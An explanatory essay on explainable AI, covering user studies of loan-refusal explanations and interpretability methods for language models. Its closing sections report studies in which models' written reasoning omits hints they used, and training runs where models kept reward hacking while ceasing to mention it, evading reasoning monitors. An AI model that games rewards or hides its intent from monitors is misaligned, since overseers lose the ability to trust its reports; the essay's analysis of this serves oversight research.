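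| Counterfactual | decision tree or continuous function | a limit on the tree's depth, a limit on the slopes plus the counterfactual's score, or proof that no closer one exists |

The result for additive models is the most surprising, because SHAP describes them exactly. The attribution for an income of 40 is the number of points on the income curve at 40, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can have any number of steps, you can't work out the points at 41 from this attribution. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative for the classes in the middle column (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), so nobody can reconstruct an arbitrarily complex algorithm from local explanations.

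In the loan example, suppose the lender tells the applicant that savings of 13 would give a score of 31. If the lender adds that a thousand of savings never changes the score by more than 2 points, the applicant knows that 12.5 would also be enough. If the lender instead proves that saving 10.5 more is the nearest successful change to income and savings, the applicant knows that every closer combination of the two would fail. Most counterfactual software only searches for a successful change, so it can't show that closer ones would fail. Explanation cards can also supply the missing information by giving the range over which advice holds.

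These theorems are strict in one respect, since they require the recipient to rule models out with certainty. Training may favor fairly regular functions, in which case an explanation could be a good guide without guaranteeing anything. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. They leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future work.

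In another respect the standard is very low, because an explanation counts as informative even if it narrows down the predictions only slightly. The lender's 500 trees, with five questions on each path, are equivalent to a single tree with at most 2,500 questions on each path. Because the tree's depth is limited, SHAP values for this model are technically informative. But the proof relies on a sample with about as many cases as the tree could have end points, which here is up to 2²⁵⁰⁰. An applicant would need a much tighter limit on depth to learn anything from the four numbers about a future application.

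## Which explanations help the people who receive them?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people by asking them if they understand the decision or by giving them a problem that requires understanding it. The two methods often give different results.

### Confidence and ability

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, used both on the same people. The experiment had 400 French adults in four groups of 100, each representative of the population by age and gender. Everyone imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group got no explanation, and each of the others got one of these:

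- A scorecard with the points for every possible value of the model's six inputs. The applicant had 201 points and needed more than 210.
- A bar chart of Shapley values, with green bars for inputs that had helped the application and red bars for those that had hurt it.
- Two counterfactuals. The bank would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or a loan repaid in less than 12 months.

The scorecard was the complete model, while the Shapley values and counterfactuals described a small neural network. To make the comparison fairer, John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both models had the same post-hoc explanation. The two models were also about equally accurate.

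Participants first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. They then answered two factual questions about each of three abilities, so the highest possible test score was 2.

| | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Could tell whether an input had helped or hurt (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
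| Felt able to improve the application (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Could choose changes that would improve it (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Could predict other cases (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people feel more able to improve their application without making them measurably better at it. The difference between 0.49 and 0.55 could easily be chance. A red bar can show that a 26-month loan counted against the applicant, but not whether a longer or shorter loan would be better. Shapley values did best on the question of whether an input had helped or hurt, which they show directly.

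The counterfactual group averaged 1.05 correct answers out of 2, which is better than the 0.49 without an explanation but still surprisingly low. The test asked whether to request €3,500 or €1,000, and whether to repay over 8 months or 40, and both answers followed directly from the counterfactuals. Perhaps many people didn't believe that asking for more money would help. That would also explain why people without an explanation scored below 1, the average from random guessing.

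The questions about other cases favored the scorecard. One asked whether owning life insurance instead of a car would help, and the other asked the same about having more loans approved in the past. The scorecard listed the points for all of these, while the counterfactuals didn't mention them. That advantage can't explain why the counterfactual group did worse, by a statistically significant margin, than the group with no explanation. John-Mathews suspects that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the other inputs, and warns that a company could use them to do this on purpose.

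People had become more confident about predicting other cases. This makes it less likely that they noticed the gap in their information and chose "I don't know", which scored the same as a wrong answer.

John-Mathews concludes that developers should prefer simple models to post-hoc explanations where possible. The results support this for a scorecard with six inputs, where a person can answer each question by comparing two lines. They don't show that people could use a scorecard with 50 inputs.

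### When people think they have enough information

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied the effect of giving people several kinds of explanation together. They trained a model on 70 percent of 480 home loan applications and showed 397 people refusals that it produced for the rest. One group learned only that a company had refused the loan. A second group also saw the inputs and the applicant's values for them, a third got a ranking of the inputs by importance as well, and a fourth got all of this plus three counterfactuals.

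| Information | Adequacy of the information (1–5) | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Inputs added | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Importance added | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Counterfactuals added | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Adding the inputs had no statistically significant effect on how adequate people found the explanation, but adding each input's importance did, and so did adding counterfactuals. No single addition significantly increased trust, although the groups shown importance rankings trusted the system more than the group told only of the refusal.

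The adequacy score measures whether people think they received enough information about the decision and how the company reached it. Schoeffer and colleagues call this informational fairness. The score doesn't measure whether people understood the information or whether the decision was fair. The last column also favors the explanations, because it counts anyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

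The experiment also can't separate the value of counterfactuals from the value of more text, since only the group with the longest explanation received them. All four groups judged the same model, so Schoeffer and colleagues couldn't test whether more information about an untrustworthy model reduces trust in it, as they say it ideally should.

The written comments are more revealing than the scores. Some people assumed that the company was discriminating because gender was one of the inputs. Many felt better once they learned that gender ranked last among the inputs. One participant found it odd that the length of the loan ranked so low when changing it would have secured approval. The two explanations were compatible, because the ranking described the model's accuracy over many applicants while the counterfactual described one refusal. However, the explanations didn't include this distinction.

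Others wanted to know whether being married helped or hurt, a question about influence that none of the explanations answered. People also disliked counterfactuals that contradicted their expectations, such as one that recommended a shorter loan.

Later research supports the finding that explanations tend to increase trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, reports a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people were more likely to consider a decision fair if they received clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had made the decision. Neither result shows that the systems people trust deserve that trust.

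### Spotting a lender's mistake

A refused applicant may want to know whether to challenge the decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested how well people can judge this for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine being five different loan applicants and to accept or challenge each decision, and paid them for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was flawed, for example by ignoring a relevant fact about the applicant.

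Belton and colleagues randomly gave each person one of four explanations:

- a list of all the data available to the algorithm
- only the inputs that were important to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule added

The list of data worked best on average. It helped people challenge flawed logic, perhaps because they could see which facts the lender had, but it made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who were told more about how the algorithm worked felt more able to judge its decisions, but on average judged them less well. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four was better than no explanation.

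Belton and colleagues suggest that more information might do harm because a mistake is harder to find in a longer text. They also suggest that people who see the rule may check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights also corrected its worst mistake less than people who could not.

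Belton and colleagues therefore found the same gap between confidence and ability as John-Mathews, in a sample 22 times as large. They didn't find the same advantage in showing people the whole rule, but the two experiments set different tasks. John-Mathews asked what the bank's model would do, which people can work out from a scorecard. Belton and colleagues asked whether the decision was right, which people can't learn from the rule alone. An applicant who plans to reapply needs to know what the model would do, while one who plans to complain needs to know whether its decision was right.

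Belton and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched the predictions of their own simplified model of who would fall behind on payments. A participant could have had sensible reasons to disagree with that model and still have been marked wrong.

### Does the explanation make a decision seem fair?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) compared four styles of explanation in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Two of them correspond to the questions of how much each input matters and what would change the result. The third described a similar person from the past, and the fourth gave group statistics, such as outcomes for people of the same age or gender. The decisions being explained were all unfavorable and included refused loans, missed promotions, expensive car insurance and frozen bank accounts.

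In the main online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases with one style of explanation or none. The style generally made no significant difference to how fair they thought the process was or whether they thought the person deserved the outcome. It did affect ratings of the process in loan cases, though that result only just reached significance, and ratings of whether the system had considered appropriate factors.

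A further 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style mattered, and explanations based on a similar person got the lowest ratings, most consistently when compared with counterfactuals. In separate interviews with 19 people, some objected that one person's failure is weak evidence about another's prospects. Some also thought a refusal was more acceptable if the applicant could have done something to change it.

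Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same style get used to it and focus on the details of each case. Most refused applicants receive one explanation from one lender, so the larger experiment is probably the better guide to their reactions. The smaller experiment is more relevant to people who apply to several lenders and compare the replies.

#### Recognizing discrimination

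Binns and colleagues invented their explanations, so there was no real model to check people's fairness judgments against. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used the same four styles of explanation with a real model that predicted rearrest from the Florida data behind the COMPAS controversy. They trained one version on the original data and another on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each of 160 online workers in the United States rated the fairness of six predictions. For two of them, changing the defendant's race could reverse the original model's prediction.

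People rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and these two predictions as less fair than the others. The counterfactual widened the gap between these two predictions and the others significantly more than the list of weights did. This makes sense because readers of the counterfactual could see directly that a different race would have changed the prediction. The list also included race, but readers had to work out for themselves that it had made the difference.

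The effect depended on whether participants thought race was a fair factor to use. About a third considered it fair or neutral, and the counterfactuals didn't lower their ratings in the same way. Dodge and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to be especially good at exposing the problem in the original model. Their first analysis found no evidence of this (p = 0.66), and the effect became significant (p = 0.03) only after they accounted for participants' views on using race. The finding is plausible but needs to be replicated.

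The software in this experiment also changed each input in turn, so it always listed race when changing race alone could reverse the prediction. A search for only the nearest counterfactual could miss race in such cases.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to decide who should get parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a display of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white male and female parole candidates, so that differences in the decisions would come from the participants rather than the records.

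People's decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the bias display than when they decided alone. The improvement over AI recommendations without the display was marginal, so much of the benefit may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced. A random number generator produced the bias displays, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether they can recognize a biased model.

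John-Mathews's paper describes a more direct test, which was still in progress in 2021. The test would show another 400 people a bank that refuses applicants because they are women, and measure whether each kind of explanation reveals this.

### Decisions made with a model's advice

Explanations also go to people who use a model's output as advice, such as loan officers and doctors. The most useful evidence on whether explanations improve their decisions is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how often people chose the right answer. It expresses the effects in standard deviations so that studies with different tasks can be compared.

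| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, compared with no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

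Most of the benefit comes from the advice, and the explanation adds very little. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred. Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with the lowest risk. When Haag excluded the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero.

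The difference between the explanation types in the table is not significant, even though attributions appear to work better than counterfactuals. The range for counterfactuals includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict a model's output, so the results don't conflict with John-Mathews's. A counterfactual could help an applicant change a decision without helping a loan officer judge whether it was correct.

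Haag reports that in an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found a similarly small effect, which was not significant.

#### Why the benefit is so small

An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell good advice from bad. An attribution describes how a model arrived at its output, whether or not the output is right, and it may make wrong advice look well-founded. According to Haag, some experiments found that explanations improved decisions, while others found a negligible or harmful effect.

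An experiment in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) may help explain such conflicts. In it, 200 people sorted items by price with an AI's help, some with attributions and some without. The researchers counted how often someone switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer of these mistakes. But perceived transparency also went with greater trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with more mistakes. The experiment found no comparable effects on how often people corrected a wrong answer by following good advice. It randomly assigned the explanations but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, so it is weaker evidence about these causes than about the explanations' overall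 effect.

If too much trust is part of the problem, explanations that reduce it may help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's advice, and showed them only when a user's trust was high. At those times, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 percent and the accuracy of final decisions improved by 8 to 20 percent. Showing counter-explanations constantly helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them carefully. The effects of showing them selectively look much larger than the averages in Haag's meta-analysis, but they apply only to moments of high trust, when people have the most to gain from a warning.

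An explanation's correctness also matters. In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study with 136 participants, imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. A loan officer may therefore have to judge whether both the AI's advice and its explanation are correct.

### Imagined refusals and untested designs

All the loan experiments asked people to imagine a refusal or to judge somebody else's. A person who needs the money might read an explanation more carefully, or might be too upset to take it in. Belton and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, which encourages attention but doesn't recreate a real refusal. The samples also varied. John-Mathews's sample matched the French population by age and gender, while Schoeffer and colleagues' participants were under 26 on average, and nearly half of them were students.

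Each experiment also tested a particular presentation of an explanation. To show importance, John-Mathews used colored bars, Schoeffer and colleagues used a ranked list without numbers, and Dodge and colleagues used rows of plus and minus signs. If people do badly with one of these, the presentation may be the cause, rather than attributions in general. To find out, researchers would have to test several presentations of the same explanation.

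Which counterfactual people are shown also matters. Most software looks for the nearest one, but people may prefer another. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study with 20 online workers, whose preferred counterfactual matched the nearest one in only 63.81 percent of cases. They then built a model of how people choose, which predicted preferences with 84.37 percent accuracy. The pilot was tiny, and people may not be able to make the change they prefer, but the result is a reason not to treat distance as a measure of effort.

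Another idea is to give people a range instead of a single value, such as any savings above 12,500. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) sets out an experiment on house prices to test whether such ranges improve understanding, and notes that few developers of counterfactual methods have tested them on users. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose also use ranges and still need this kind of test. Ranges may not be enough, because John-Mathews's counterfactuals gave them and people chose the right change only about half the time.

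A more direct test would randomly assign different explanations to real applicants who were refused a loan and record how many later got one. None of these experiments tracked whether anyone later got a loan.

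## How are the four questions answered for language models?

The loan formula receives four inputs and computes one score. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model, a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The prompt, the text the model receives, contains the lender's rules, a credit report, bank statements and a letter from the applicant. The model writes a page that ends with a recommendation to refuse the loan. The applicant can still ask the same four questions, but someone first has to decide what counts as an input and what counts as the output.

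### Choosing the inputs and the output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the smallest possible input is a token. A ten-page application might have 5,000 tokens, and few people could use an attribution with that many numbers. Many of the numbers would also mean little alone. In "has not defaulted", for example, the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. Sentences and documents are easier units to read but coarser, so a high value for the credit report doesn't show which entry in it mattered.

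Removing an input is also harder than in the loan formula, where removing the past default means changing a yes to a no. Deleting "defaulted" from "The applicant defaulted on a loan in 2019" leaves a broken sentence, and the model may respond to the bad grammar. Deleting the whole sentence leaves normal text, but an application with no information about defaults is different from one with a clean record. The choice between deleting and rewriting can change the explanation as much as the choice of baseline can.

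The output is a problem too, because a language model calculates scores for tokens rather than decisions. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one, often partly at random. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the whole response has a probability of only about 0.00003. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which add up instead:

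log p(response) = Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

A response's probability depends on its exact wording. "I recommend refusal" and "the lender should decline" express the same decision but have different probabilities. Researchers can avoid this problem by explaining a single token, such as "refuse" in a one-word answer, or by having a person or another model compare what two responses mean. Because of random choice, the same prompt may also lead to a refusal on one run and an approval on the next, so anyone testing a changed prompt should run both it and the original several times.

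### Tracing the computation

A person with a language model's weights could in principle check every calculation, but there may be billions for each token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe these calculations in terms people can understand. Most language models consist of layers with two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. The MLP consists of neurons, units whose activity depends on the numbers they receive.

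Many neurons are active in apparently unrelated texts, so researchers often replace them with units that are easier to label. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, did this at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They call their units "features", but these are patterns inside the network, not inputs, so they are called internal features here. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how information flows from the prompt to one output token:

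1. The researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from internal features. Training penalizes activity, so only about a hundred internal features are active at each token.
2. For the prompt they want to explain, they substitute this network for the MLPs. They add back whatever it gets wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the final output exactly matches the original model's.
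3. They calculate each internal feature's direct effect on later ones as its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. The effects arriving at an internal feature add up to its activity before a threshold applies.
4. They remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically makes the number of nodes ten times smaller and reduces the behavior explained by 20 percent.
5. They examine the texts in which each remaining internal feature is active, label it, and group similar ones together.

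The calculation in step 3 resembles gradient × input, but it divides up every intermediate step as well as the final output. An attribution graph therefore shows how the algorithm works by combining thousands of small estimates of how much each part matters. Each graph applies only to one prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented organization. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", an 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes from the word to features that favor its first letter, and then to features that favor the output "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model's attention goes, which the method doesn't explain because it holds attention fixed.

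Reading a graph takes a lot of work because, even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group nodes with less human labor. The resulting graph also depends on how much the researcher prunes. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for instance, keeps the internal features that account for 80 percent of the effect on the output and the connections that account for 95 percent. Outsiders can make such graphs for popular open-weight models using software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

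#### Testing a proposed mechanism

A graph can match the model's output and still be wrong about how the model produced it, because the substitute network may use a different mechanism. Researchers test this by strengthening or suppressing an internal feature in the original model, then checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes were generally in the direction their graphs predicted, with some deviations.

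A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed an intermediate step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This change in the answer is much stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the label "Texas" alone.

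Showing that a model plans also requires evidence about timing. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen set two conditions for concluding that a model plans a rhyme. An internal feature must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and changing that feature must affect the word.

Like partial dependence, these interventions can mislead because they may push the network into a state that no real text produces. The method also leaves a lot unexplained. Without the corrections from step 2, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token only 50 percent of the time. That test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80 percent confidence. The companion paper reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight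 for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

### Can people understand single neurons?

Researchers had switched from studying neurons to studying internal features because of a theory called superposition. According to this theory, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and mixes unrelated concepts in each one. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

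In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of the original examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated what share of "neuron poles" people can understand, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles.

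| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The figures are a big change from 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then. Cammarata describes one neuron that responds to text about the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

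He argues that many apparently mixed neurons have grown from one idea into neighboring ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also acknowledges that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as "one thing". Someone who considers "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated would get a lower figure than 90 percent.

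The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, reports that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions fit them, and that these descriptions help predict when they will be active. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written through a fellowship program at another company, Anthropic. They studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the Bible, where John is the author of the fourth Gospel.

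Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off to see how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether this knowledge is useful. The neurons that the researchers selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The researchers could also use neurons to steer a model's behavior about as well as with trained methods. The neurons' labels would be unlikely to work this well if they merely sounded convincing.

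#### How much remains unexplained

The 2026 results mostly concern what Lipton called decomposability, which is whether each part of a model makes sense by itself. As with the lender's 500 trees, understanding each part isn't enough to understand the whole. A person who can label 90 percent of a network's neurons may still be unable to explain how thousands of them produced a recommendation.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, examined how many neurons such an explanation would need to cover. Tigges and colleagues had kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that one model selects for a token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai allowed the same increase in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent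 in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. Larger models are therefore sparser, but a complete account of one token gets longer.

According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be reasonable, because Hilton's is about the workings of whole models and Cammarata's is about labels for their parts. The November papers weaken Potts's criticism, at least for the claim about single neurons. However, these papers studied open models, and *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*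 (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs.

### Which passages influenced the answer?

An applicant is more likely to ask which document led to the refusal than which neurons did. The direct test is to remove a document and run the model again, but this fails when two documents contain the same information. Suppose the credit report and the applicant's letter both mention the past default, and the model answers with one word:

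| Documents in the prompt | Probability p of "refuse" | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report and letter | 95% | 2.94 |
| Credit report only | 95% | 2.94 |
| Letter only | 95% | 2.94 |
| Neither | 30% | −0.85 |

Together, the two documents raise the probability of refusal from 30 to 95 percent. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one document at a time would measure no effect for either.

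Context attribution solves this by removing passages in random combinations. Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced a well-known version in *ContextCite* (2024). It works much like LIME, but the switches are passages, usually sentences. The weighted sum predicts the probability that the model would give its original response after each deletion. The software first converts these probabilities to log(p / (1 − p)), as in the table, so that large effects aren't squeezed into the range between 0 and 1. A penalty sets most weights to zero, and the remaining ones are the importance scores.

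Without the penalty, fitting all four rows of the table gives the credit report and the letter a weight of 1.90 each, which is also their Shapley value. The weighted sum is approximate because it can't represent that the second document adds nothing once the model has the first. When the model has neither document, the sum predicts a 53 percent probability of refusal instead of the actual 30 percent.

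Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 random deletions were often enough, even for contexts with many more sentences. This is possible because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. After each deletion, the software only calculates how likely the original response would have been, so the model doesn't have to write a new one. In their tests, deleting the top-ranked sentences reduced the response's probability more than deleting those chosen by methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of wording. The scores also predicted the effects of new random deletions better.

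A passage can support an answer without being important to how the model produced it. A chatbot may cite a document that agrees with a statement it would have produced anyway. If the model learned during training that lenders avoid people with past defaults, deleting the lender's own rule about defaults may not change the refusal. Context attribution would then correctly assign the rule no importance, even though the rule justifies the decision. It also can't measure the influence of the training data, because it varies only the prompt.

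The result also depends on which part of the response the software explains. The page about the refused applicant may contain a summary of the bank statements followed by a recommendation based on the credit report. An attribution for the whole page could rank the bank statements first because they affect more of the words. An applicant who wants to know the reason for the refusal needs an attribution for the recommendation alone.

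### What edit to the prompt would change the answer?

A counterfactual for a language model is an edited prompt that leads to a different answer. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing* (2020), by Alexis Ross and colleagues, presents MiCE, an early method for finding similar edits to a text classifier's input. MiCE first trains a separate language model to fill in missing words so that a text fits a given label. To explain a classification, it hides the words to which the classifier is most sensitive and has the editing model fill the gaps for the opposite label. It then varies how many words it hides, looking for the smallest edit that changes the classifier's decision.

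For the loan, such a method might turn "The applicant defaulted on a loan in 2019" into "The applicant repaid a loan in 2019". Ross and colleagues judged edits by three measures:

- The flip rate is the share of texts for which the method finds an edit that changes the decision. It corresponds to validity for tables.
- Minimality is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original text. The loan edit replaces one word and deletes another out of eight, which gives 0.25.
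- Fluency compares how predictable the original and edited texts are to a language model. A ratio close to 1 means that the edit made the text no less natural.

The smallest edit is often useless, so researchers also measure fluency. A typo in the applicant's name might change the recommendation, which would be useful to the model's maintainers, but it isn't a reason for the refusal. A fluent edit can still describe an implausible case, such as "The applicant earns 40,000 and saved 900,000 last year." Researchers can also ask people to rate how natural an edit is, but people may not notice that two documents now contradict each other. If an edit removes the default from the letter but leaves it in the credit report, each document may look fine on its own.

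When the output is a long passage, almost any edit to the prompt changes some of the words, so we need to define what counts as a different answer. *CELL your Model* (Ronny Luss and colleagues, 2024) uses a scoring function to do this. Its software looks for a slightly modified prompt whose response, for example, contradicts the original response or is less preferable. Changing the scoring function can change the counterfactual, as changing the lender's threshold does for the loan formula.

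An edit that changes the model's decision doesn't by itself give the applicant recourse either, because it may change something the applicant can't, such as the credit report. Applicants can rewrite their own letter, but if a more confident tone is enough for approval, the counterfactual has exposed a weakness in the lender's process.

### Can the model explain itself?

A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, which no scorecard or decision tree can do. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and any chatbot will give reasons afterwards if asked. These explanations can address all four questions in plain language. But the same network generates them, and they may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

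*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That is a valid way to reach 95, but the attribution graph showed a different method.

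#### The hint test

Researchers can check a model's written reasoning without knowing its whole computation if they plant an influence themselves:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option A.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

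*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an earlier study by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), used subtler cues, such as examples in which the correct option was always A. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed such a cue, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models that write long reasoning before answering. They used six kinds of hints and adjusted the results for answers that would have changed by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.

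The test is convincing because the comparison in steps 1 and 2 establishes that the hint influenced the answer. But acknowledging the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning accurate. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The hints were also easy to use without any written work. When METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the test in 2025 with hints that a model had to work through step by step, the models almost always wrote about the hint. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide when the model needs it to reach the answer.

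#### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

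| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the behavior got worse.

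In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop. However, the affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025, when they deliberately penalized a model for writing about its intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it.

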